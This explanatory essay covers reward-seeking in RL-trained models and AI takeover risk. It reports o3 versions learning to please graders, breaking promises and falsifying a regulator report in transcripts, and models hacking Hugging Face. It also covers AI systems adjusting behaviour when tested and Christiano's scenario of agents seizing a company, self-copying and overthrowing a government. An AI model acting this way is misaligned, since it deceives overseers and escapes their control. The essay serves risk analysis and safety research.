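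| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The researchers use log-odds for their other tests because percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much further toward those limits. They found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to a regulator. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the company's leaders would treat a broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke the promise.

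These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI sold. When the researchers used harmless differences in coding style instead of honesty, the increase was clear in two of their four main programming tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

The effect may not appear in every model trained this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or something else about o3's training may have caused the effect in o3.

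Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, thinks reward-seeking explains the Hugging Face incident. He says training had surely never rewarded the models for hacking Hugging Face, but they had learned to pursue high scores and generalised from that. If he is right, the incident resembles CoinRun, in that the agent was skilful in a new situation but had the wrong aim. Other explanations are possible, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had relaxed their restrictions.

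### Why more varied training may not correct the aim

Moving the coin around in training helped because it separated the intended aim from the unintended one. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will get a high score in every new environment, so training would not select against it.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more variety could even make reward-seeking more common. In its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

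A simplified calculation shows how variety in training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a habit's odds rise by 1% in each round where it raises the score. With only one environment, a trick that works there and the general strategy of pleasing the grader both gain in every round, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten environments used equally often, a trick that works in only one gains in 100 rounds, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. The general strategy gains in all 1,000 rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 21,000, so it could start out thousands of times rarer than the trick and still overtake it.

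Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honesty. The quality of the graders matters more. If they always reward the intended behaviour, both strategies score equally well, and people who can't tell them apart in training may not find out which one the model learned until it meets a situation with no grader. If the graders make mistakes, the reward-seeking model scores higher.

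Broad training may be enough to make models competent at unfamiliar tasks, as Amodei expects, but it could also strengthen an unintended aim that carries over just as widely. That risk depends partly on whether companies improve their graders as fast as they add training environments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) that an AI's motives have to prevent rogue behaviour even when it would succeed. Developers can check that a model follows instructions when the stakes are low, but they can't safely give it thousands of real opportunities to seize power and correct it each time it takes one. They therefore have to rely on good behaviour carrying over to a kind of situation missing from the training data, so safety depends on out-of-distribution generalisation.

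### Christiano's estimates

In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano said the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if AI companies went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they don't slow down. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

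He expects this so soon mainly because AI is taking over more and more of AI research, which could suddenly speed that research up. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point. He believes that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

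He also doubts that companies could stop in time. Their security is too weak, so if they built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it. Their risk assessments may also fail to detect that things are going wrong. In the scenario he describes, agents inside an AI company take control of it and copy themselves elsewhere, as Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. Billions of copies then take over the computers that the internet runs on, and finally overthrow the US government.

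Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If the same 50% applied to a superintelligence built within the next year, the one-in-three chance of building one would put that year's risk at about 17%, which fits "significantly more than 10%". That one-in-three chance is broadly in line with Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% before 2029, and much higher than Erdil's 20%.

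Christiano's estimates do not depend on today's models generalising well. He argues that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, and that even one trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. In his scenario, AI-run research solves much of the generalisation problem before the takeover, perhaps only months before. Poor generalisation would then protect people only while it held back the research.

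His one-in-three estimate therefore depends, like Patel's forecast, on whether AI can invent better ways to learn, which is uncertain. Two leading models did poorly at this in Epoch AI's test, which is a reason to put the chance within a year below one in three. But the test was too small to rule out a rapid change.

### How much the date changes the risk

The effect of a generalisation forecast on the overall risk is easy to calculate. Let S be the event that researchers solve the generalisation problem within three years. The chance of serious danger from agents in that period is then

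P(danger) = P(S) × (risk if solved) + P(not S) × (risk if not solved).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 30% if the generalisation problem is solved. The table shows the total risk for two forecasts and two views of the risk from agents that still generalise poorly.

| Risk if not solved | Total if P(S) is 20% | Total if P(S) is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% |

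The new forecast adds 7.5 percentage points to the risk, nearly doubling it, for someone who thinks agents are mostly harmless until they generalise well. It adds only 3 points for someone who thinks hacking, research and persuasion could be enough to make them dangerous. In general, the increase is the change in P(S) multiplied by the difference between the two risks.

In this example, the forecast matters less than the opinion about partial generalisation. If P(S) stays at 20%, moving from the first opinion to the second adds 12 percentage points. Someone worried about the next three years might therefore learn more from studying what current agents can do than from refining forecasts of when the generalisation problem will be solved.

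An earlier solution could reduce the risk if better generalisers follow human intentions more reliably. If the risk were 10% with a solution and 20% without one, raising P(S) from 20% to 50% would lower the overall risk from 18% to 15%. The evidence on reward-seeking makes such a gain in reliability less plausible for systems trained with current methods, but a new way of learning might produce aims differently.

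The formula has no term for when in the three years the problem is solved. A solution found in the last month would leave little time for harm before the deadline, so someone who expects a late solution should assign a lower risk to the case where the problem is solved. The formula also keeps the two risks fixed, although companies and governments could lower both.

### Preparing by date or by observed ability

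A government or company could set a deadline for its preparations, for instance by requiring strong security at AI companies by 2030. It would probably base the deadline on a median forecast, which is risky because, even if the forecast is right, there is an even chance that the generalisation problem is solved sooner. Agents could also become dangerous before the problem is solved. Even if the median date is far off, someone could find a breakthrough at any time. For protection against serious harm, the early end of the forecast range is a better guide than the middle.

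The alternative is to wait until tests show that agents have reached a certain level of ability. This works only if the preparations are quicker than the AI's progress. If an ability doubles every d months and a precaution takes L months to put in place, work on the precaution has to begin when the ability is at

2^(−L/d)

of the dangerous level. Suppose agents became dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Nobody knows whether that is the right level, but it shows how early the work would have to start. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a precaution that takes six months has to begin when the horizon is about 53 hours. One that takes a year has to begin at about 17 hours, and public models have already passed that.

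Companies can cut off an agent's internet access quickly, so they can reasonably wait for evidence before doing it. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign government takes much longer, so a company that waits for a test result could start too late. Consistent with this, Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their models and research, because a company that can't prevent theft can't safely slow down later.

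Tests are also a better guide to existing models than to the next ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organisation was moving its main effort from testing models for scheming to studying how scheming arises in training, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The ARC-AGI-3 scores of July 2026, for example, gave little warning of the jump in September.

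The abilities to watch depend on how dangerous agents could be before the generalisation problem is solved. Someone who expects little danger before then could watch for human-like sample efficiency and continual learning. Someone who thinks partial generalisation is enough to make agents dangerous would set separate thresholds for hacking, AI research and persuasion, and would not treat an agent's poor results in other fields as evidence of safety.

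Neither approach is sufficient if a model behaves differently when it is being watched. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can become aware of tests and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 directly that its grader and its users preferred different coding styles, it recognised the contrast as a test and sided with the users. Training such beliefs into a model, as they did with o3, makes the test harder to recognise. A developer could repeat that experiment at intervals during training and investigate as soon as the gap begins to grow, before the model has the skills to do much harm.
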